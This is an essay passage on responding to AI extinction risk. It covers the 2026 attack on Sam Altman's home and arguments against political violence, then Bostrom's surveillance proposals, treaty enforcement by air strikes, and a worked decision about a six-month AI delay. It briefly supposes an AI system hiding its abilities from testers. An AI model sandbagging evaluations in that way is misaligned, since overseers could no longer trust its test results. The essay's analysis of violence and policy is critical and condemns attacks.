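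The essay recommends working to improve humanity's odds of survival even if they stay very low. Yudkowsky measures progress by the logarithm of the odds, so doubling them counts equally wherever they start. Going from about 1 to 2 per cent is then as great an achievement as going from 50 to 67 per cent. He also warns against adopting a clever scheme and then acting as if it will succeed, a mistake desperate people are especially likely to make. But the measure counts only the odds of survival, so the earlier argument for why people shouldn't trust themselves with violence is still needed.

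*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which Yudkowsky wrote after the attack on Altman's home, argues mainly that violence wouldn't work. A ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, because a system built in another country would be just as deadly. If one executive left, his company would replace him, and if one company closed, its researchers would join others and its rivals would buy the chips. In his view, stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity. Yudkowsky says that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 worked for international controls instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would not have stopped countries from wanting the bomb.

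He does support states using force to enforce a ban. He treats it differently because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid punishment, but can't predict what a stranger with a grievance will do. One commenter accepted that predictable force is better but pointed out that some governments use force unpredictably too.

Yudkowsky compares violence against AI developers to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. In both cases, he thinks, the act is wicked, but that doesn't make it effective. A commenter objected that the attacker wouldn't recognise his own reasoning in this comparison, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman influences AI. Another thought Yudkowsky should have distinguished the claim that violence achieves nothing from the claim that it achieves less than peaceful methods.

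I think both objections are right. Removing one developer might delay AI slightly, and people who calculate the value of a pause think even short delays can matter. Developers also say that someone else would build AI if they didn't, and critics who reject that excuse can't easily use it to argue that attacking a developer is pointless. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that violence is worse than the alternatives, which is easier to defend because it takes into account the damage violence does to peaceful campaigns.

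He also says that statistics show nonviolent movements are more successful. The evidence on public support is less clear. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read about real or invented protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from no effect. Commenters said that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works, and that these experiments can't measure what violent groups achieve through intimidation. But the experiments don't show that violence helps, and they mostly concern protests, which people are likely to judge less harshly than an attempt to kill someone at home.

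### Whether rejecting violence is inconsistent

Some people think it is inconsistent to expect extinction but condemn violence. In a social media post that thezvi quotes, João Camargo says that if AI leaders will probably cause human extinction, assassinations are "clearly justified", so nobody who condemns them can really believe in the danger. Other posters thezvi quotes call people who fear extinction cowards for staying peaceful. A commenter in an online debate argued more politely that if the chance of doom is very high, expected value supports anything that would prevent or slow it.

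A doctor who is certain that a patient will die still has no reason to give him a drug that doesn't work. Similarly, someone can think extinction is 95 per cent likely and reject violence because she thinks it wouldn't reduce the risk, doesn't trust her own judgement about it, or accepts a moral constraint. The higher she thinks the stakes are, the more she has to lose if an attack discredits the people trying to prevent extinction.

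The charge is stronger against people who object to violence only because it doesn't work. Critics asked Yudkowsky whether he would support terrorism if it were practical. According to one commenter, he denied having said that and linked to his 2008 essay. So he is not inconsistent, but his 2026 essay makes the practical argument far more prominently than the moral one. thezvi defends this emphasis, arguing that nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, so its ineffectiveness is what needs explaining. The practical argument may also be the only one that could persuade someone who has decided to ignore morality.

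### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Police say the same man then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. They arrested a 20-year-old from Texas there. Nobody was hurt. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that the arrested man had travelled to the city to kill the chief executive of an AI company.

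Gold (2026), in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, reported that police found the suspect with a document calling for the killing of AI executives and their investors. His writings warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings cited in The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. California charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other offences, and he could face 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him separately with offences involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. The U.S. Attorney told ABC News (2026) and other reporters that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

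The suspect pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. AP's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* reported that his lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with the danger of AI. She had earlier called the case a property crime at most and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems. The district attorney replied that the suspect had carried out a targeted attack and that prosecutors had the evidence to prove it.

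At a hearing in July, Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but that the defence wasn't seeking it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. As of July, no court had decided what he did or what state of mind he was in.

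If the defence is right about the psychosis, the attack is little evidence of what fear of extinction leads a sane person to do. The suspect may have taken his ideas from campaigners, or he may have sought out those ideas because he was already ill. Fear of extinction could also have led him, while ill, to choose a target he would not otherwise have chosen.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack and wished Altman and his family safety. It said the suspect had joined its public online chat about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other involvement with the group. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that a moderator had warned the suspect in December, after he posted an ambiguous message, that calls for violence would lead to a ban. OpenAI said it welcomed good-faith debate, but that violence against anyone,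 on any side, had no place in a democracy.

Yudkowsky wrote that Altman, like everybody else, should have nothing to fear except the law. thezvi called political violence ineffective and said it would be immoral even if it worked. He also found people cheering the attack in the comments on an Instagram post, for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

### Whether warnings share the blame

Altman initially linked the attack to a critical magazine article about him, which he called incendiary, and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. He later said he regretted the word "incendiary". Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reported that his original blog post also called people's fear of AI justified.

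Other people blamed warnings of extinction directly. thezvi quotes the commentator Shoshana Weissmann, who wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such attacks and had to stop. He says a White House official made a similar complaint, and that someone else called for an end to activism by non-experts.

A ban on warnings that AI could cause extinction would cover much of the AI industry, including Altman, who signed a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. More importantly, whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether someone might react to it violently. If AI could kill everyone, people need to hear about it to prevent it peacefully. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders of a movement should ask their supporters to behave, but says they can't succeed every time, because any large population includes some mentally ill people.

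One reader of thezvi's post objected to separating causation from moral responsibility, because drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they didn't intend but could have foreseen. The same reasoning could apply to people whose warnings foreseeably lead to an attack. The comparison shows that good intentions aren't always an excuse. But drunk driving endangers people for no good reason, while a warning may save them. Speakers therefore deserve more blame if they have poor grounds for what they say, or if they could have said it just as clearly in a less inflammatory way.

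PauseAI argues that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because people with legitimate fears and no way to act on them may end up acting alone. This is plausible and a reason to keep such groups open to frightened people. If the allegations are true, though, the movement didn't prevent violence in this case. thezvi thinks PauseAI still needs to take the possible effects of its language more seriously, and he criticised it for using its statement about the attack to argue that the world needs a thriving pause movement.

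He suggests that campaigners who believe building superintelligence would probably kill everyone may say so, and say how likely they think it is. They should not call developers murderers or say that the companies brought the attack on themselves, even if they think this is accurate. This rule has a real drawback, because it asks people to keep some sincere opinions to themselves. But a forecast is only a claim that a technology is dangerous, while calling someone a murderer also declares a particular person guilty, and an attacker needs to believe in that guilt to think of himself as defending the innocent.

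## What may governments impose to prevent extinction?

Yudkowsky rejects private violence but wants governments to use force if necessary to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Unlike a lone attacker, a government can act with the authority of voters, announce its rules in advance and let courts correct its mistakes. But its power also reaches everyone in the country and can last for generations. A government that searched 50 million homes for forbidden computers could do far more harm than any single criminal, even if it never physically hurt anyone.

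### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than wise policy.

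An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery were enough. Students would soon work out the method, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from circulation. Punishment wouldn't deter someone willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

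The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. Many people also act selfishly, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. So the hypothesis can be true even if no technology could cause extinction.

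Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- Powerful states have strong reasons to cause it, for example if whoever launches nuclear weapons first can disarm the other side.
- Many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- A technology has a hidden danger, so responsible people cause a disaster by accident.

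Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the second group, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. The remedy for this kind of vulnerability is cooperation between states. Closer surveillance of ordinary citizens may not help, and he thinks it could make conflict between states worse.

### Watching everybody

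For the first kind of vulnerability, the other remedies are weak. Stopping all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Making people less destructive would help only a little, since a single person may be enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause one might reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones helps, but some weapons may have no adequate defence.

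The remaining option is policing that stops people before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software detects suspicious behaviour, and officers who review the recordings can send police or a drone. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

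A government might also lock up people it merely suspects. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people. To stay within that limit in a world of 8 billion, a test for finding plotters could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000. An error rate of one in 1,000 would put 8 million innocent people in prison.

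Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for mass surveillance and stronger global governance, and a stronger reason the more likely a black ball is. He offers "no judgment" on whether the case for these powers outweighs the case against, and he doesn't say that governments should build this system. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

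A critical essay on the EA Forum, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, led to a dispute about what Bostrom was recommending. Its author said that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance, and that this would be unhelpful even if his vulnerable world hypothesis were true. In the passage the author quotes, Bostrom writes that civilisation would need such surveillance for general protection against easy mass destruction. He doesn't say there that the protection would justify the surveillance, but the passage appears under the heading "Policy Implications", so it is easy to read as advice.

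### When the protection is the danger

A government with enough power to stop every attack could also suppress all protest, and lasting totalitarian rule is itself an existential risk. Bostrom accepts that political progress might end if a harmful ideology captured a world government, because that government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some invention will destroy humanity, and universal surveillance would cut this to 2 per cent. If surveillance also had a 10 per cent chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, the total risk of existential catastrophe would rise to 11.8 per cent. Surveillance would lower the total risk only if the chance of dictatorship were below about 8 per cent. Someone who thinks life under a dictatorship would be much better than extinction can accept a higher chance, but she still has to subtract the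 danger of dictatorship from the benefit of surveillance.

The danger of dictatorship is also a state risk. A 0.1 per cent chance each year that someone seizes the system and never gives it up comes to about 0.5 per cent over five years, but 9.5 per cent over a century.

Governments would need time to build a surveillance system, but a dangerous discovery might give them only days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a means of oppression that somebody only has to switch on. He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it. If three bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and those chances were independent, the chance that all three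 were corrupt would be 0.1 per cent. If one ruling party appointed all three, the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

### Supreme emergency

Surveillance restricts innocent people without killing them, but some governments have killed innocent people in wartime. In 1940, Germany controlled most of western Europe, and Britain had few ways to strike back except by air. It went on to bomb German cities. Some people defended the bombing as a response to a supreme emergency. Michael Walzer later developed this argument into a full doctrine, as Bellamy notes in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*.

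Walzer's doctrine requires that the danger be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He argued, with some hesitation, that Britain faced such a danger early in the war. But he thought the emergency had ended well before the bombing reached its peak, so it could not justify most of the civilian deaths.

Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the supreme emergency doctrine as a narrow exception that permits attacks on civilians only when necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, contrasts the doctrine with the stricter view that civilians' protection from lethal violence is absolute.

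Human extinction is clearly grave enough, but a catastrophe that might happen at some unknown date is hard to call imminent. A 10 per cent chance of disaster over the next ten years is roughly 1 per cent a year. If that were enough for an emergency, a government could claim one every year, and Walzer's exception for a desperate moment would become a permanent power.

We should judge imminence by whether this is the last good chance to prevent the disaster, not only by how soon the disaster would come. If an asteroid were due in ten years and only a rocket launched this year could deflect it, waiting until the asteroid was close would be foolish. A particular AI project might meet this test if a government had strong evidence that it was about to produce a superintelligence likely to kill everyone, and that nothing milder would stop it. A general forecast that AI is dangerous would not meet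 the test, because it doesn't show that the time for treaties and inspections has run out.

*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, a chapter on Walzer, considers whether a country's enemies could also invoke the doctrine, and which stakes count. If the United States may bomb a Chinese data centre because it fears extinction, China may bomb an American one for the same reason. If permanent domination by a rival is also horrifying enough to count, either country could claim an emergency just because the other was ahead.

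Supporters of such strikes may say that the targets would be computers, not people. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that Walzer is wrong to reserve the idea of supreme emergency for intentional killing, because a government that foresees innocent deaths already faces the same moral problem. If thirty technicians work in the building at night, their deaths would need a justification even if the pilot didn't want to kill them.

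### Enforcing a treaty with air strikes

Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calls for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs and a limit on computing power that would get stricter as algorithms improved, with no exemption for armies. Yudkowsky argues that if a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike. He also wants governments to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange, and says nuclear-armed allies should run some risk of one.

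Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The headline exaggerates, since someone can accept a small risk of nuclear war without preferring nuclear war to advanced AI. But Yudkowsky doesn't say how much risk is too much, which depends heavily on how dangerous the data centre is.

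Suppose the data centre has a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, the minimum that Shulman and Thornley assume. Counting only people alive today, a strike that is sure to end the danger would be expected to save more lives than it takes if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below 8 per cent. If the strike has only a one-in-four chance of stopping the project for good, the limit falls to 2 per cent. Someone who thinks the data centre has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone would accept up to a 38 per cent chance of nuclear war for the same unreliable strike. A leader who overestimated the danger from AI could therefore start a nuclear war to prevent a disaster that would not have happened.

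*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) answers that strikes may not be needed. Once leaders understood that the race endangered them all, the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep them to a treaty, provided each could check that the others were complying. This would work on a leader who believed in the danger, but not on the leader it is most important to stop, one who thinks his own superintelligence would be safe.

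### A treaty with rules for using force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since drafted a treaty that is much more specific about the use of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those using more than 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

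The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point out that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without being monitored. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes. The research ban would seriously restrict the specialists it directly affects, perhaps tens of thousands of people, but it would be much less intrusive than monitoring everyone.

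If a member had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of these rules, it could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The draft calls these "Protective Actions" and attaches several conditions:

- Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions or other milder measures come first.
- The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
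- It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
- The treaty's executive council reviews every action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such actions are escalatory, but they don't estimate how likely one is to start a war. Only members would promise not to retaliate. The council would begin with only the United States and China, so a country that ordered a strike could be one of the two judging it.

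The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are not very reassuring either. The cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 hit a country that had no nuclear weapons to respond with. North Korea, as they also point out, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. The countries most able to build superintelligence are more dangerous to attack than Iran or North Korea.

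One objection to the treaty is that it enables authoritarian rule. Its proponents reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply is strong if people can control superintelligence. If they can't, the case for the treaty rests on preventing extinction. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that the treaty's powers are safe, so those powers still need limits.

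### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system that could work without a treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state wouldn't try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If one tried anyway, its rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if everything else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks, but they acknowledge that these steps could lead to broader hostilities and suggest ways to contain a conflict.

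The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that many people credit with preventing war between the superpowers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on striking back after an attack, which is hard to miss, whereas MAIM requires a state to recognise a dangerous project and strike first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly notes that the approach depends on outsiders being able to see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

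Even fairly good intelligence might not be enough. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when it is, and in 10 per cent of the years when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is only about 32 per cent, so a state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

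Better defences could make a plan of mutual sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, which would make the situation "dangerously unstable". Wildeford also doubts the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

In defence of deterrence, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that building superintelligence would push states towards conflict anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would indeed consider sabotage even without a published theory, but the theory could still encourage an attack by making it seem routine. Deterrence also lacks the agreed inspections of MIRI's treaty, so a state that has stopped development can't easily prove it.

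### Powers that outlast the emergency

In November 1974 the British Parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. Police could hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and ministers could ban people from Great Britain. The act was meant to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. The Irish Republican Army was still setting off bombs for most of that time, which gave Parliament a reason to renew the powers, but the permanent law came two years after the Good Friday peace agreement.

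An American case is more encouraging. After the attacks of September 2001, the Patriot Act gave the government wider access to business records, under a power due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the power was up for renewal, and let the power itself lapse in 2020. The expiry date helped, but only after people knew how the government was using the power.

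A restriction can also last because the danger persists. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. The law is still in force, and the danger that prompted it remains. A ban on superintelligence research might also have to last for decades, so its safeguards would matter more than those of a law meant to last a few months.

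Necessity is the most useful safeguard at present in the case of AI, because a government that can enforce a ban by inspecting data centres has no good reason to read everyone's messages. It would protect people much less if dangerous training could be done on home computers. The research restrictions in MIRI's treaty are partly meant to keep that from becoming possible.

Requiring intrusions to be proportionate to the harm they prevent restrains governments less than one might hope, because even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction saves many lives in expectation, and an official could use that to justify almost any intrusion. The other safeguards don't weaken as the stakes rise. A court can ask whether a narrower search would have worked, and an independent reviewer can ask whether the evidence was good, however many lives the government says it is saving.

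MIRI's draft treaty would last indefinitely, with its members meeting every three years to review it. Amending it would require consensus on the executive council, so either the United States or China could keep the main restrictions in place by refusing to change them. If the treaty had an expiry date, either country could pursue superintelligence by waiting until then and refusing to renew the restrictions. One compromise is to keep the ban on dangerous training permanent, but make each country's powers to search, detain and spy on people expire unless its legislature renews them.

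## How should a person or an organisation decide under such stakes?

Most people who face these choices have no agreed figure for the risk and, unlike a legislature that must renew its emergency powers, no set date for reconsidering. They can still work through the questions in an order that makes mistakes easier to spot. Suppose a member of parliament has to decide whether to support a law that would delay the launch of more capable AI by six months.

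### Seven steps, applied to a six-month delay

She should begin by writing down the risk as a range. The surveys and forecasts described earlier would support something like 1 to 25 per cent. She needs only an average to calculate an expected value, but with a range she can see whether her answer depends on which experts are right. If the delay is worthwhile at both ends of the range, she can decide without settling their argument.

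A decision-maker faced with a wide range of estimates can't just choose the one she likes. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord imagines a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others think it could take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

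Next she has to estimate how much the delay would change the risk, because a huge danger is no reason to pass a law that doesn't affect it. If safety research lowers the risk of a launch by 10 per cent a year, six months would take 1.3 percentage points off a risk of 25 per cent, 0.5 points off a risk of 10 per cent and 0.05 points off a risk of 1 per cent. She should also allow for the chance that a delay raises the risk. If the law has a 70 per cent chance of cutting the risk by one point and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by one point, the expected cut is only 0.4 points.

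Then she should list who would lose, since a total can hide large losses to one group. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 31 million in six months. Even if AI would have prevented every death from its first day, a six-month delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut extinction risk by about 0.4 percentage points, because each point saves an expected 80 million lives. The table shows the net number of lives, in millions, that the delay would save or lose.

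| Change in extinction risk | AI would prevent every death | A quarter of deaths | A tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | +49 | +72 | +77 |
| Falls by 0.4 points | +1 | +24 | +29 |
| Falls by 0.1 points | −23 | 0 | +5 |
| No change | −31 | −8 | −3 |
| Rises by 0.1 points | −39 | −16 | −11 |

With a starting risk of 10 per cent and research that lowers it by 10 per cent a year, the delay is worthwhile even in the first column. With a starting risk of 1 per cent, the delay is worthwhile only if AI would prevent less than about 13 per cent of deaths. So she can't ignore the experts' argument unless she thinks AI's medical benefits would be fairly small.

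A slow rollout doesn't make the loss from a delay much smaller, because even if AI's cures took ten years to reach patients, a six-month delay would still make them arrive six months later. Counting years of life instead of lives changes the result more. If the people who die during the delay would otherwise have lived another ten years, and the average person has forty left, the break-even cut in risk falls to about 0.1 percentage points. That adjustment disappears if AI would have given everyone centuries of life.

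She can also reduce the harm to patients by exempting specialised medical systems. Nate Soares wants governments to stop training of general-purpose AI, but according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*, he would let work on cancer research continue. She should also list the risk of not delaying, which falls on everyone. Ord thinks people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, and a parliament could require the same of an AI developer.

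Once she has listed the downsides, she can rule out ways of getting the delay that violate a moral constraint, such as threatening engineers. She should do this before comparing the remaining options, because a figure like 80 million lives can make almost any act seem justified.

Among the remaining options, she should prefer reversible ones, because opinions about AI change quickly. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and was praising them two months later. Wiblin had also recorded a video about why experts had started to expect AGI later, and their mood was already changing again by the time he published it. If a parliament delays a launch and learns it was wrong, it can end the delay early, but it probably couldn't undo a disastrous launch.

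She should also ask who else could check her judgement, since the people most ready to act alone are often those who most overestimate the benefits. The best people to ask know the subject and have nothing to gain from her answer. Being an AI expert isn't always enough. Field asked experts whether they knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are better than people at a task. Among those who knew it, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Experts who are already worried may be more likely to study safety, so this doesn't prove the first group right, but it is a reason to ask the experts on each side whether they have considered the other side's arguments.

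Finally, she should say before the vote what evidence would end or extend the delay. For example, the law could let launches resume once independent testers had found no dangerous behaviour in agreed tests, and extend the delay if a system hid its abilities from the testers. Without such criteria, if nothing goes wrong for six months, supporters can claim that the delay is working and opponents can claim that it was unnecessary.

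The law also needs a default in case the evidence is unclear, which it probably will be after only six months. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause for this reason. As he uses the words, development resumes automatically after a pause, but a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for ending it. A moratorium protects people better against a premature launch, but patients could wait much longer than the calculation assumes, and more than 31 million could die.

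A company can follow the same steps, but it may later drop the conditions it sets in the last one, as Anthropic did with a condition under which it would pause. A company that wants others to believe it will keep its conditions should give an outside body the power to enforce them.

### How each side fools itself

Despair can make every plan look equally hopeless, so a person stops comparing them. She might abandon a project that would lower the risk of extinction from 90 to 89 per cent because everyone will probably die anyway, even though by her own estimates the project would save 80 million lives in expectation.

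Even certainty that everyone will die can be comforting, because the person no longer has to live with not knowing, and further bad news hurts less. If someone's estimate of the risk rises after bad news but never falls after good news, they may be holding it for comfort.

Worried people may also fall for clever schemes. A plan with six steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of working, has only a 12 per cent chance of success, but it may look promising to someone who checks the steps one at a time. She should be especially suspicious of a plan that works only if nobody outside her group hears about it.

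Developers are also tempted by money and prestige. A developer whose shares will make him rich if the next model succeeds has a reason to believe it is safe, and even if he is honest, he may look harder for evidence that it is. He could ask himself whether he would give the same estimate of the risk if a competitor had built the model. The desire for prestige may be harder to notice, because it can feel like responsibility. It shows when a developer is sure that he is more careful than his rivals but can't say what they would have to do to change his mind. The belief that he is more careful matters because the argument for building AI first depends on it.

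Convenient optimism often starts with a reasonable statement of uncertainty. A developer says that the risk could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent, then makes plans that are sensible only if it is 1 per cent. Ord criticises governments for making the same mistake when they hear that nobody knows when AGI will come and then assume whichever date suits them.

None of this shows which side is right. Campaigners can also gain money and fame from their forecasts, and developers may know things about their systems that nobody else does.

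### Advice for people who expect the worst

Yudkowsky's *Death with Dignity* advised people to keep improving humanity's odds even if they stay very low. landfish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts that goal but objects to the slogan because it makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. It suggests "playing to your outs" instead, a strategy from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and plays so that she can win if she draws one. With AI, landfish thinks, people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new safety methods or policies that buy time.

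Yudkowsky himself warned against staking everything on an improbable scheme, and "playing to your outs" sounds rather like that. Asked whether the slogan encourages crazy or violent acts, landfish answers that most such plans are unlikely to work and that it doesn't excuse bad ones. Some commenters still worried. A *Magic* player can know what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well, so someone who can think of only one may take terrible risks for it and ruin others she hasn't noticed. One commenter added that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so the harm done by a few readers who misunderstand the slogan could outweigh the good done by many others.

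landfish called this a legitimate concern but replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 still killed more than a dozen people. The commenters are right that the slogan needs a strong warning. It is good advice for someone who has already ruled out wrongful acts and asked others to check her plan, but it could encourage someone who has done neither.

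Hope may also be useful in its own right. landfish talked to a leading safety researcher who had become less motivated after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. Other people who expect catastrophe try to keep working without much hope. They compare their situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, and advise letting the grief stay rather than escaping it through more comfortable beliefs. People can grieve and still enjoy a meal or time with their children. An advantage of this advice is that it doesn't depend on finding a promising plan.

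Ord's advice is more useful to people who don't know what to expect. His median date for AI that could take over the world, and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress, is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He therefore wants people working on AI safety to prepare as a group for both early and late dates, though each person can concentrate on one.

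### Where to work

Ord disagrees with people who think AI is coming so soon that only projects lasting a year or two are worthwhile. He thinks a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first. But if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a short project, it is still worth at least five times as much. He suspects that people avoid long projects partly because they would feel foolish if AI made four years of work useless, even though the decision could still have been a good one.

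Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, reports on a student who was afraid she might not live to graduate. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent every year, far higher than most estimates, a student with three years left would still have a 73 per cent chance of living to finish her degree. The fear of dying first is therefore a weak reason to leave. Wanting to start safety work while it can still help is a better one, though she should ask whether the university would let her come back.

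People already working at AI companies have to decide whether to stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026) and called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had left in February, warning that "the world is in peril". But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say why he was leaving, so his departure is weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe leads people to change careers.

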